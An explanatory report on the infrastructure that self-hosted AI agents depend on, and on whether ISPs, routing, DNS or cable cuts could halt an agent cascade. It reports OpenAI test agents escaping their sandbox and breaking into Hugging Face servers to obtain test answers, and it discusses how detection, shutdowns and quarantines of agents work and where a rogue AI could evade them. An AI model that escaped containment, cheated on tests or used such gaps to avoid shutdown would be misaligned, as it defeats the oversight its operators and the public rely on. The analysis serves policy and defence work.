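# Infrastructure that self-hosted AI agents still depend on, and whether it could slow a cascade

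## What a self-hosted agent still depends on

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act as well as write. Some of the text the model produces is instructions, such as to open a web page, run a command or send a payment. The program carries these out and returns the results to the model. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by the blog Inside Privacy, describes agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. Many agents run as a service on an AI company's computers, but a self-hosted agent runs on a machine that its operator owns or rents.

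The best-known example is OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that works in the background, takes instructions through a messaging app, and can handle email, calendars and purchases. The developer Peter Steinberger released it as Clawdbot and renamed it twice in one week of January 2026. Cloudflare's *Introducing Moltworker* (2026) describes people rushing to buy Mac minis, small desktop computers, just to run it.

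People who self-host an agent do not always self-host its model. A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Some developers keep that file private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's programs send requests to the model. Others publish the file. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the think tank CFG, defines these open-weight models as systems whose parameters anyone may download and adapt, and warns that once released "they cannot be contained". Running a downloaded model on the agent's own machine is called local inference, and it sends no requests to any AI company. Many OpenClaw users do not use local inference. Cloudflare's instructions, for example, connect the agent to Claude, which Anthropic runs on servers elsewhere.

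AI companies can't control an agent with a local model through the usage limits, monitoring and account closures they apply to customers. The agent still depends on everything beneath those commercial services, which is loosely called "below the application layer" here. Network engineers define the term more strictly and place the internet's naming system in the application layer, but here it counts as infrastructure, along with chips and power stations.

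### One purchase, step by step

Suppose an agent on a computer in someone's flat has to watch a shop's website and buy a spare part with a digital currency once the part's price drops below 40 dollars.

The computer and its router need electricity. The model's weights sit in the memory of a graphics chip, or another processor with enough room for them, and each word of output takes a round of arithmetic on those weights. The model produces an instruction to fetch the shop's page before any data leaves the building.

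The agent program passes the request to the operating system, which controls the chip, the files and the network port. The machine then looks up the shop's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), a distributed directory that turns names such as example.org into addresses. That query and all later traffic travel over the line of an internet service provider (ISP), which connects the flat to the internet. Beyond the ISP, the request crosses other networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share which addresses they can reach. It then arrives at the shop's server, which the shop may well rent from a hosting provider. The server either returns the page or rejects the request.

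The model finds a price of 38 dollars and produces an instruction to pay. Wallet software on the same computer signs a transaction with a secret key, without needing anyone's permission. But the money doesn't move until the transaction enters the blockchain, the shared ledger that records who holds the currency. Validators, the computers that help decide which transactions enter, have to accept it. On a secondary chain built on top of another blockchain, an operator called a sequencer puts the transactions in order. If the owner had given the agent a payment card instead, a bank and a card network would have to accept the payment.

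These dependencies matter at different times. The machine needs power every second, and it needs a connection, a name lookup and a working server whenever it acts on the outside world. It needed the chip's maker only before the purchase, and the site that offered the weights only on the day of the download. Cutting off power can stop an agent that is already running, but cutting off the supply of chips or weights affects only later agents, not the installed base of machines already in users' hands. Losing the connection has an intermediate effect, because the model keeps producing text but the agent can neither see the shop nor pay it.

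### Where the model runs and where the machine stands

Which companies are in that chain depends on whether the operator has the agent call its model over an API or run it locally, and on whether the machine is at home or in a data centre.

| | Machine at home | Rented machine |
|---|---|---|
| Model called over an API | The AI company can close the account or withdraw the model. The ISP can restrict the line. | The AI company can close the account or withdraw the model. The hosting provider can disable the machine. |
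| Model run locally | No AI company or hosting provider is involved on the agent's side. The ISP, the power supply and the device's own software remain. | The hosting provider can disable the machine. No AI company is involved. |

The columns differ greatly in practice. *Silent Brothers*, a survey of self-hosted models by the security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, notes that cloud providers can disable a machine, revoke its credentials or block its traffic. In homes and on small rented servers, it adds, "these levers often do not exist". That seems too strong for the small servers, since whoever owns the hardware can turn it off, but there is no security team with the contractual or legal authority to demand a shutdown.

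The dependence in the top row is also weaker than it looks. For instance, to improve reliability, Cloudflare's gateway for AI requests lets a customer name a second provider in case the first one fails. An agent set up that way may keep running on another company's model if it loses access to the first.

### What the surveys can and cannot count

The joint survey looked for computers that ran Ollama, a free program for running AI models locally, and answered requests from the open internet. Over 293 days it recorded 175,108 of them in 130 countries, on more than 4,000 networks. The estimated share in homes depends on how the networks are classified. By network type, 56% of the computers were on fixed-access telecom networks, the group that includes household ISPs. In a classification with broader tiers, 32% were on telecom and residential networks and another 32% were on the networks of the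 largest cloud companies. Between 16% and 19% could not be assigned to any category.

Counting machines also overstates how much home machines matter. More than a third of the hosts appeared only once during the period, while 13% of them produced nearly 76% of all sightings. Home machines tended to store more models but were less often running one at the time of a scan. SentinelLABS concludes that the hosts look residential by count, but the always-on machines behave more like cloud services. A measure aimed at household connections would therefore cover many machines but a smaller share of the activity.

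Not all of these machines are agents. About 48% advertised support for tool calling, which lets a model trigger other software. An agent could use those machines, but the figure doesn't show whether one did.

Counts of OpenClaw itself are more direct but harder to compare. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026, up from around 1,000 less than a week before, with at least 30% on Alibaba Cloud. In February, the security firm SecurityScorecard reported 135,000. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026), which queried Censys' data, found 63,070 on 31 March. About half of those were on three Chinese cloud providers: roughly 14,000 at Tencent, 12,000 at Alibaba and 5,400 at Baidu.

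CyberDesserts reports a drop of about 53% after the February peak, but the peak and the later figure come from different companies' scanners, so the difference may not reflect a real decline. Even the two Censys figures come from different searches, one for web page titles that still carried the project's older names and the other for a software label on particular network ports. These numbers support little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate of tens of thousands of visible installations.

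The larger gap is that scans miss installations that don't accept outside connections. A scanner sends a request to an address and waits for an answer. OpenClaw and Ollama accept connections only from their own machine unless the operator changes a setting, and an agent can work without incoming connections because it opens its own to fetch pages and send payments. The surveys therefore count only installations that someone exposed, by choice or by mistake. Censys warns that the concentration on Alibaba probably reflects this bias, and that many operators reportedly reach their agents through protected tunnels that a scan would miss. CyberDesserts makes the same point about the decline: when an operator closes the port, the agent drops out of the count but keeps running.

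The number of self-hosted agents is unknown, and so is the share running in homes. The OpenClaw counts do not separate installations that use a local model from those that call Claude or a competitor, so the most independent arrangement, a local model on a home machine, has the least data. The true share of home machines is probably higher than the scans suggest, because a computer behind a home router is usually harder to reach from outside than a server in a data centre, but how much higher is unknown.

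### Two cases with an off switch

Two episodes from the summer of 2026 show what it is worth to have one company in charge of the weights.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models, including an internal research prototype, with reduced safeguards. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the test answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July and later said that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. Although the agents had acted over the internet, their weights never left OpenAI's computers. The AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional concludes that, if all else had failed, someone could have physically unplugged the machines running them.

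OpenAI could lawfully shut its agents down completely, but someone first had to notice what they were doing. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents regained internet access on 8 July, and eleven days passed before a security alert led to an investigation on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs that day and later quarantined the prototype's weights. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion on its side and made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect that intrusion to its own agents until 20 July. An internal OpenAI team had seen agents misusing the network in late May, but the significance of this did not reach the people who handled the security response in July.

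The other case ran much faster. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access by any foreign national to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order under its export control powers, and that Anthropic disabled the models late the same day. Anthropic did so even though its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the grounds for the order, which the company understood to be a narrow method of bypassing the model's safeguards.

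The order covered foreigners, but Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 for all users, Americans included. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access returned the next day. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

A self-hosted agent that relied on Fable 5 lost its model that evening, no matter where its machine was. The shutdown would not have affected an agent running a downloaded model. Blockchain Commons, which promotes what it calls self-sovereign computing, took the shutdown as proof that a government can turn off a frontier model overnight, and advised people to own the model, the hardware and the keys. If many operators follow that advice, each shutdown will leave fewer agents that the next one can affect.

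How many could follow it is disputed. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, on an agent that has moved to outside hardware: "They can't unplug you." John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, replies in the same article that the smartest current models need massive data centres, which few places in the world could host. The Ollama survey is consistent with Thickstun's point for homes, where the most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, which is small for the field, and most were compressed to fit ordinary hardware. An agent that needs one of the largest models is more likely to run in a data centre, where a hosting provider can act. This constraint may loosen, because CFG finds that open-weight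 models are quickly closing the gap with closed ones.

### Five seconds in May 2010

A cascade is a harder problem than a single misbehaving agent. It is a chain reaction in which one agent's action triggers others faster than people can respond. Financial markets have had automated cascades for years, and the best-documented one happened on 6 May 2010.

At 2:32 that afternoon, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its selling program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and ignored price and time. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes the summary of US regulators' joint report on what followed. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold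 faster. Between 2:41 and 2:45 the price fell by more than 5%.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The chairman of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, told Congress that May that this function was meant to stop "the domino effect of one stop order triggering others". A stop order is a standing instruction to trade once the price reaches a set level. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and buyers came back. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange's owner, CME Group, said the price rose more than 40 points in the three minutes after trading resumed.

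The cause is disputed. CME Group (2010) objected that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and that it did most of its selling while prices were rising. The exchange and the regulators agree about the pause, though no one can test what would have happened without it.

The exchange could pause E-Mini trading for five seconds because every order had to pass through its system. The pause did not switch off any trader's program, and the fund's program went on selling until about 2:51, as the market rose.

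The pause did not directly apply outside that system. Individual shares kept falling after 2:45, some to a penny, and most did not recover until about 3:00. This was partly because many trading firms had set their own systems to pause when prices moved too far, and when they all withdrew at once, few buyers were left. Stopping some participants in a cascade can make it worse for the rest. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel the most extreme trades, more than 20,000 of them.

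Self-hosted agents share no such exchange. Some may trade on the same market, where a similar pause could work, but others send messages, rent servers or order goods from thousands of unconnected sites. They do share the underlying infrastructure, but nobody built it as a circuit breaker for software agents.

### Reach, delay, selectivity and bystander cost

Four tests make it possible to compare measures as unlike as a trading halt and a power cut.

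Reach is the share of the agents in a cascade that a measure affects. The 2010 pause affected everyone trading the E-Mini but did not directly affect trading in individual shares. Reach is hard to estimate for self-hosted agents because the scans don't provide a reliable count of how many there are.

Delay is the time between noticing a cascade and a measure taking effect. The exchange's software detected the danger and acted on it in one step, while Anthropic needed part of an evening after the order arrived. Most of the eleven days at OpenAI do not count as delay because they passed before the alert, so a measure can come far too late even when its delay is short.

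Selectivity is how well a measure affects only the agents involved and spares everyone else. The Fable 5 shutdown had poor selectivity because the company could not tell the people named in the order from its other customers. An ISP or a power company trying to identify homes with an agent would have the same difficulty, with less information.

Bystander cost is the harm a measure does to people and systems outside the cascade. It usually rises as selectivity falls, but duration matters as much. The E-Mini pause applied to every trader but lasted only five seconds. The Fable 5 order left users it was never aimed at without the model for nearly three weeks.

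## Internet providers and the individual connection

An ISP can restrict a home agent's connection without visiting the home. It knows who pays for the line and which address it serves, but not what runs behind the router, so the hard part of any measure an ISP takes is choosing the right households.

### What an ISP can see and do

Encryption hides the contents of most internet traffic from the ISP. But the ISP needs a packet's destination address to deliver it, and can also record the packet's size, direction and time. It often learns the site's name too, because many customers send it their DNS lookups unencrypted, and the opening message of an encrypted connection usually contains the name. Customers can hide most of this by encrypting their lookups or sending their traffic through an intermediary.

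During the spare-part purchase, the ISP would see repeated visits to the shop's address and then a short exchange with a server that relays blockchain transactions. A person who kept reloading the page and then paid would leave much the same record. The router also makes it harder for the ISP to tell which device made the connections, because it usually puts the agent, the television and everyone's phones behind one public address.

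The mildest response an ISP can make is to notify the customer. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, collects data on infected connections and passes it to ISPs, which write to the customer, according to BSI's *Notification of a botnet infection from your provider*. An ISP can also slow a line, but this would disrupt the household's video calls before it affected an agent that sends short requests, which need little capacity. Filtering blocks or redirects traffic to particular addresses. Joint government guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends that ISPs tell customers about such filters and address lists.

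An ISP can go further and quarantine or disconnect a customer. *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012) describes two kinds of quarantine network, or walled garden. A leaky one blocks only destinations that the ISP considers malicious, while a strict one blocks nearly everything except an approved list.

### Recognising AI traffic

Encryption leaves the timing and size of packets visible. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, and many services send each piece as soon as it is ready, so these patterns partly reflect the software at the other end.

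Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used this to recognise agents that run on remote servers. They wrote prompts that made each of 50 agents use its main functions, and recorded the encrypted traffic between user and agent. Their system, AgentPrint, counts the packets and bytes in each short time slice of a recording and feeds the counts to a neural network. It identified the agents with an F1 score of 0.866 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of an agent's recordings that the system recognises with the share of identifications as that agent that are correct. That test included only the 50 agents. When the researchers added agents absent from the training data, the median score stayed above 0.80.

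Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tried to identify the model instead. They ran ten open-weight models on their own server, sent each model 60 prompts 100 times, and recorded the encrypted answers streaming to a client. They report a headline balanced accuracy of 97.7%, which is the share of each model's recordings that the classifier labels correctly, averaged across models. Guessing would score 10%. In the detailed results, accuracy is 95.67% with the full set of traffic measurements and 92.2% when the choice widens to 20 models. In a separate test, wrapping the prompts in extra instructions cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

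People run models like these at home, but the experiment imitated a cloud service, with the answer crossing a network from server to client. The benchmark also covers teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, and a classifier identified the kind of task with about 86% balanced accuracy. Those agents used a local model through Ollama, but the researchers captured the traffic on the computer's loopback interface, an internal channel that an ISP can't observe.

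For a hosted model, an ISP may not need a classifier, because the destination address often identifies the AI company. The benchmark excluded addresses by design.

### What is left when the model runs at home

When an agent's model runs locally, the stream of words that both studies rely on never reaches the ISP's network. The ISP carries only the traffic from the agent's tool use, such as fetching a page or submitting a payment. The size and timing of a downloaded page depend mostly on the site's server and the connection, rather than on which model requested it.

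An agent's tool use can still leave a pattern, such as opening dozens of sites in a minute or checking a price every five minutes through the night. PersonaFingerprint, a 2026 study cited by Pouryousef and colleagues, found that encrypted traffic from model-driven browsing can expose broad user personas. But price trackers, news readers and backup programs also make automatic requests at odd hours. An ISP would have to distinguish agents from these programs, and neither AgentPrint nor the benchmark tested that. High scores for recognising hosted agents and streamed models are therefore weak evidence that an ISP could find a local agent.

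### One subscriber in a thousand

Suppose someone nevertheless built a good classifier for local agents. An ISP has a million subscribers, and 1 in 1,000 runs the agent the ISP is looking for. The classifier catches 97% of those subscribers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

It then flags 970 of the 1,000 real cases, along with 9,990 of the other 999,000 subscribers. The chance that a flagged household really has the agent is

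970 / (970 + 9,990) ≈ 0.09, or about 9%.

Catching more agents would hardly help, because even if the classifier missed none, only 9.1% of the households it flagged would be real cases. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more. At a rate of 0.1%, about half of the flagged households would be real cases, and at 0.01%, about 91% would be. The share would also rise if agents became more common. If 1 subscriber in 100 ran one, about half of the households flagged by the original classifier would be real cases.

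Testing each household twice probably would not solve the problem, because a price tracker that looks like an agent on Monday will look like one on Tuesday. If the errors were independent, requiring two flags would raise the share of real cases among flagged households to about 90%.

The figures in this example are invented, and the accuracy scores above can't supply real ones. A closed test among 10 models or 50 agents includes no ordinary households, so it can't show how often the classifier would wrongly flag them. The harm from a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the response. Ten thousand unnecessary letters would be a nuisance, but disconnecting everyone the classifier flagged would cut off ten uninvolved households for each one with the agent.

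### The Mirai trial

The best evidence on restricting individual connections comes from Mirai, a family of malware that takes over cameras, video recorders, routers and similar devices. Attackers use networks of infected devices, called botnets, to flood targets with traffic.

Mirai was much easier to recognise than an agent. When it searched for new victims, it put the destination address in a packet field that normally holds a random number. Sensors on unused internet addresses could therefore identify it with very few false alarms, without anyone inspecting a household's other traffic.

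For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a European ISP that had several million customers. The ISP's strict quarantine network allowed access to 41 domains, including webmail, banking and antivirus sites, and showed the customer a page explaining the infection. The study followed 220 infected customers. The researchers randomly assigned 123 of them to quarantine, an email or no notice for 14 days. The ISP had quarantined the other 97 in the preceding months with an older version of the notice.

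| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, new notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, older notice (not randomised) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |

Email had no observable effect, but quarantine did. Among quarantined customers, 92% got rid of the infection, compared with 74% of those who received no notice. That difference is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because each group had about 40 customers. The rate without notice was high partly because restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory, and people restart devices for many reasons.

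The ISP reached few of its infected customers. It acted on daily reports from the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks infected machines, and those reports covered only about a tenth of the infected customers that the researchers' own sensors detected. The ISP never quarantined business or mobile customers.

Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 177 customers in the Netherlands (*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, 2021). Among the 95 who answered a survey, 43 of the 50 who received a notice were free of malware, compared with 23 of the 45 who didn't. The ISP also quarantined most of the customers it notified. It could not tell customers which device was infected, so it sent everyone the same five steps, and only 24% of those notified completed them all.

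### Cutting off is faster than repair

The median of 26 hours is the time until the infection was gone. A strict quarantine blocks nearly all of a customer's traffic as soon as it takes effect, even if nobody has fixed the device, and that would be enough to interrupt a cascade. Repair time determines how long the household stays cut off, so it affects the harm to bystanders more than it affects the delay in interrupting a cascade.

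Even so, the ISPs' procedures were far too slow for a cascade that develops in minutes. A daily report can be many hours old when it arrives. Rodríguez and colleagues left out customers whose infections were detected at a weekend, because the ISP's abuse department was closed. In the earlier trial, the quarantine network was sometimes full, and the ISP sent only an email. An ISP with an accurate list and an automatic system could move much faster, but the Mirai studies did not test this.

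Quarantine is also hard to scale. Nearly half of the quarantined customers in the study by Çetin and colleagues called the help desk. At that rate, the 10,960 households flagged in the example above would make about 5,000 calls. The researchers note that only a fraction of ISPs have quarantine networks, because the networks cost money to run and may drive customers away. In *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues later started from the premise that quarantine "works but is costly and difficult to scale". They looked for alternatives in more than four years of infection data and found that networks with fewer other security problems also had fewer Mirai-like infections. Fixing those problems may prevent infections, but it can't stop a cascade that has already started.

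### The home botnets of 2025 and 2026

Recent botnets gave ISPs a stronger reason to act, because the attacks hurt their own customers. The security news site Krebs on Security (2025) reported in October that Aisuru, a botnet of about 300,000 devices, had just produced a flood of nearly 30 trillion bits per second. In one attack, 11 of the 20 largest sources of traffic were US ISPs. Infected devices sent out so much data that neighbours' internet service suffered.

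When Krebs asked the ISPs for comment, Charter cited its network monitoring and the security products it offers customers, and Comcast said its network was coping. Neither mentioned quarantine. An engineer at the network security company Netscout warned that a cleaned device is generally reinfected within minutes of being plugged back in. Laboratory tests in the Mirai study are consistent with this, but only 5% of the customers in the study were reinfected within five months. The researchers could not explain the difference.

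In January 2026, a small ISP asked on a network operators' mailing list how to stop traffic from infected customers, and operators disagreed. Suresh Ramasubramanian argued for detecting attacks as they leave the network and cutting off the customers responsible. Beckman (2026), in *ISP Operators AISURU/Kimwolf botnet*, answered that the attack traffic from a single home looks normal, and that the botnet encrypts the lookups it uses to receive orders. Beckman added that customers break no rule by using all the bandwidth they pay for.

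The biggest disruptions targeted the infrastructure behind botnets rather than customers' internet connections. In March 2026, US authorities seized domains and servers behind Aisuru and three other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices (Krebs on Security, 2026). In November, Google took legal action against the domains and servers that controlled another botnet, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

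BadBox is malware that came preinstalled on streaming boxes and photo frames. In December 2024, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said that every ISP with more than 100,000 customers was legally required to redirect BadBox traffic to a sinkhole, a safe server that receives messages meant for the criminals, The Record reported. This cut off the attackers' access to the devices without the ISPs having to disconnect anyone.

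Such a filter is selective and does little harm to bystanders, but it works only if the devices contact known addresses for their orders. A self-hosted agent gets its instructions from its owner and its own model, so there may be no such address to redirect. A filter could still help if the agents in a cascade all used one service, though the service itself could probably pause them more precisely, as the exchange did in 2010.

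### When the customer wants the agent running

Mirai's victims had no reason to keep the malware, whereas an agent's operator installed the agent on purpose. This makes a notice more useful in one respect, because the operator knows which machine to switch off and how, and might stop the agent within a minute of learning that it is caught up in a cascade. Owners of cameras infected with Mirai often had to guess which device was at fault.

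This depends on the operator reading the notice and agreeing with it. One ISP employee complained on the NANOG mailing list (2026), a forum for network operators, about customers whose streaming boxes were part of a botnet and moved terabytes of data a day. The customers refused to act when told that the box was the problem, because it gave them "free TV". People who rely on an agent for their email and purchases may be at least as reluctant to lose it.

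The quarantine systems in the Mirai studies were built for customers who cooperate. People could release themselves by filling in a form about the steps they had taken, and Rodríguez and colleagues note that even an empty form worked. Customers lost this option only after two further quarantines within 30 days, and those who did nothing were released automatically after 30 days. A determined operator could also move the machine to a different connection, in which case one ISP's restriction would achieve little unless other providers acted too.

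### Households without a connection

Quarantine can harm customers even when the ISP has identified the right household. In the study by Çetin and colleagues, 22 of the 137 quarantined customers told the ISP that they could not work. Some ran small businesses on a consumer line and reported losing money. A household flagged by mistake would suffer the same harm but have nothing to repair, so it could regain its connection only by convincing the ISP of the error.

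Losing emergency calls is a more serious risk. Many home telephones now run over the broadband line, as do some burglar alarms and medical alert devices. A quarantine network can let calls through if the ISP has planned for it, but a full disconnection stops them. A mobile phone is a substitute only for people who own one and have a signal.

An ISP could reduce these harms by blocking only the agent's traffic, but from outside the router it can rarely tell one device's traffic from another's. Detection on the machine itself would be more precise, but it depends on whoever controls the machine's software. Cutting off a whole region would not require identifying the device, but it would do far more harm to bystanders.

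### Legal limits on inspecting and blocking

In the European Union, the Open Internet Regulation of 2015 requires ISPs to treat all traffic equally. They may block or slow particular services only when necessary to comply with the law or an official order, protect the security of the network or customers' devices, or deal with congestion. They may not monitor specific content as part of ordinary traffic management. The ePrivacy Directive also protects the confidentiality of communications and related traffic data, so an ISP would probably need consent or a specific legal basis to profile every household's packet timings in search of agents.

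The security exception would cover agents that flood a network, but agents that drive up prices by buying the same goods might not threaten any network or device. An ISP would then probably need an order before blocking them. The BadBox case shows that authorities can impose a duty on many ISPs at once, but it concerned known malware rather than software that people may lawfully run.

US law leaves ISPs more room to block traffic. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the national net neutrality rules, which had prohibited ISPs from blocking lawful traffic. Some states, including California, have similar rules, with exceptions for reasonable network management. An ISP's contract usually also lets it suspend customers who harm the network.

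Inspecting traffic is more restricted. The federal Wiretap Act generally forbids intercepting the contents of communications, except where a provider must do so to run its service or protect its own rights and property. A separate statute governs recording addresses and other routing data, and it gives providers wider exceptions, including one for protecting users from abuse of the service. A US ISP could therefore more easily justify cutting off a customer whose traffic is visibly attacking others than searching all its customers' traffic for agents that have done nothing wrong.

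## Shutting down part or all of the internet

A government that cannot identify which households have agents could instead cut off everyone in an area, if the companies that run its networks cooperate. The number of companies involved ranges from a handful in some countries to thousands in others.

### How networks find each other

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, called autonomous systems, run separately by ISPs, cloud companies and universities. Each network holds blocks of numerical addresses and uses BGP to announce to its neighbours that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. The neighbours add themselves to the path and pass the announcement on, until routers around the world have an entry for each block. In the spare-part purchase, the ISP's routers look up the shop's address in these entries and forward the request to the next network on the path.

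A network can also withdraw its announcement for a set of addresses. Its neighbours then look for another path, and if they find none, they discard traffic for those addresses. The machines at those addresses keep running, but nobody outside the network can reach them.

Small networks usually pay larger ones to carry their traffic. The largest, called Tier 1 networks, can reach the whole internet through agreements with one another in which neither side pays. Many networks connect at internet exchange points, where they exchange traffic directly through shared equipment. Others link their machines to each other's by private cable.

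### Withdrawing the routes

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined whether the United States could shut down the global internet at short notice and without lengthy talks with other countries. Vermeer assumes a threat far more extreme than most cascades: an AI that has spread around the world, may be able to survive without human maintainers, and poses an imminent and catastrophic danger to people and to the US government. The paper leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

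One method is for all the Tier 1 networks to withdraw their BGP routes at nearly the same moment, which would make almost the entire internet unreachable. The US government would need to control nearly all of these companies at once, but most are probably based abroad, and nobody publishes a definitive list of them. Controlling only the American ones might isolate the United States from the rest of the world.

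Even with full control, the withdrawal might not last. Monitoring systems would detect a change on this scale and could reverse it automatically. Smaller networks also have their own links, and Vermeer thinks a highly capable AI would probably find paths across them.

Vermeer also considers a shortcut through BGPsec, an extension that lets networks check signatures on routing updates. Five regional registries sit near the top of the certificate system behind it, so revoking certificates there could make a large network's routes invalid to every network that checks. But few networks check these signatures. In a non-representative 2022 survey of participants in a routing security initiative, only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version of BGPsec.

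### Disabling the DNS root

The root servers are at the top of the DNS hierarchy. When a computer looks up example.org, it normally asks a resolver, a server that finds the answer and is often run by the ISP. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it asks a root server where to find the servers for .org, then asks one of those about example.org.

Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer considers the root servers an easier target than BGP for that reason. The government would have to take control of all 12 organisations and get them to switch off every copy or fill every copy with false records.

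Switching off the DNS root would have little effect at first, because resolvers store recent answers and some network administrators keep their own copy of the root's records. Vermeer expects most lookups to work until the stored records expire, and to fail after about a day. A cascade that develops in minutes would be over by then. Software that already has a numerical address does not need a lookup, and Vermeer thinks a capable AI could easily work that way.

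False or faulty records can take effect much faster than missing ones, as an accident in Germany showed. On 5 May 2026, the organisation that runs .de was replacing the cryptographic keys that sign its records, and the new signatures were invalid. Ohlsen (2026), in *Natural disasters and government interference*, a review for Cloudflare, reports that resolvers worldwide that check signatures rejected every lookup for a .de site until the repair late that evening. Pages failed to load and email bounced, while names outside .de worked as before. A similar outage would stop agents and human customers whose resolvers check signatures from finding a shop with a .de address, but it would not affect an agent buying from a .com address. Blocking a single domain name would affect far fewer sites.

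### Disconnecting exchange points and cables

The third method is to send crews to disconnect equipment at the busiest exchange points and at the places where undersea cables come ashore. Vermeer counts more than 1,000 exchange points with at least two connected networks, and more than 600 active or planned cables. Doing this everywhere would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement between governments. Vermeer judges a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful time.

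A partial shutdown would still do a lot of damage. A few exchanges, such as those in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and São Paulo, carry a disproportionate share of traffic between networks. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. The remaining traffic could move to satellites, connections within countries, and the private cables that large content companies run between their own sites.

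Accidental cable faults support both halves of that estimate. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) reports that a cable fault along the West African coast in January 2026 cut traffic from the Republic of Congo to 82% below its expected level for more than two days. Ohlsen found that Saint Lucia's traffic fell by about 60% that June when a fibre cut took one of the country's largest providers offline. Both countries depend on very few cables, and some traffic still got through. Countries with dozens of cables would lose much less from a single cut.

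### Containment without removal

Vermeer concludes that a shutdown would "contain, but not eradicate" a rogue AI. It could stop the AI from spreading further and keep its copies from coordinating. People would still have to find and remove those copies, and organise that work without the internet.

A shutdown would also leave ordinary agents' programs and unfinished tasks on their operators' machines. Unless somebody stopped or changed the agents in the meantime, reconnecting them could restart the cascade, perhaps with thousands of programs retrying failed requests at once. The 2010 trading halt worked partly because buyers came back during the pause. An internet shutdown would give people time to respond too, but most of them would need the internet to find out what to do.

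Some of Vermeer's objections apply less to ordinary agents. The paper doubts that shutting down BGP or DNS would be effective, largely because it assumes an adversary clever enough to get around the shutdown. An ordinary shopping agent uses standard software that returns an error when a name or route is missing, so a shutdown would probably work better against these agents than against Vermeer's rogue AI. But it would do enormous harm, which is hard to justify for anything short of a catastrophe.

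Vermeer also assesses detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 detonations, by Vermeer's estimate. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable because its effect on shielded equipment cannot be known in advance, it could cause massive damage to power grids, and other nuclear states might mistake it for a first strike.

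### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Someone has to decide that the situation calls for a shutdown before a network is shut down. RAND explored that decision in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the exercise. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. They played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president.

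In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly do both, but some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

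Players in all four runs wanted to shut down the affected machines, but they rated the government's ability to do so as poor. They did not know which systems were most at risk, which to unplug first or what the side effects would be. They also said any shutdown would need help from the companies that make and run the equipment. Many thought that responding effectively to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread so far.

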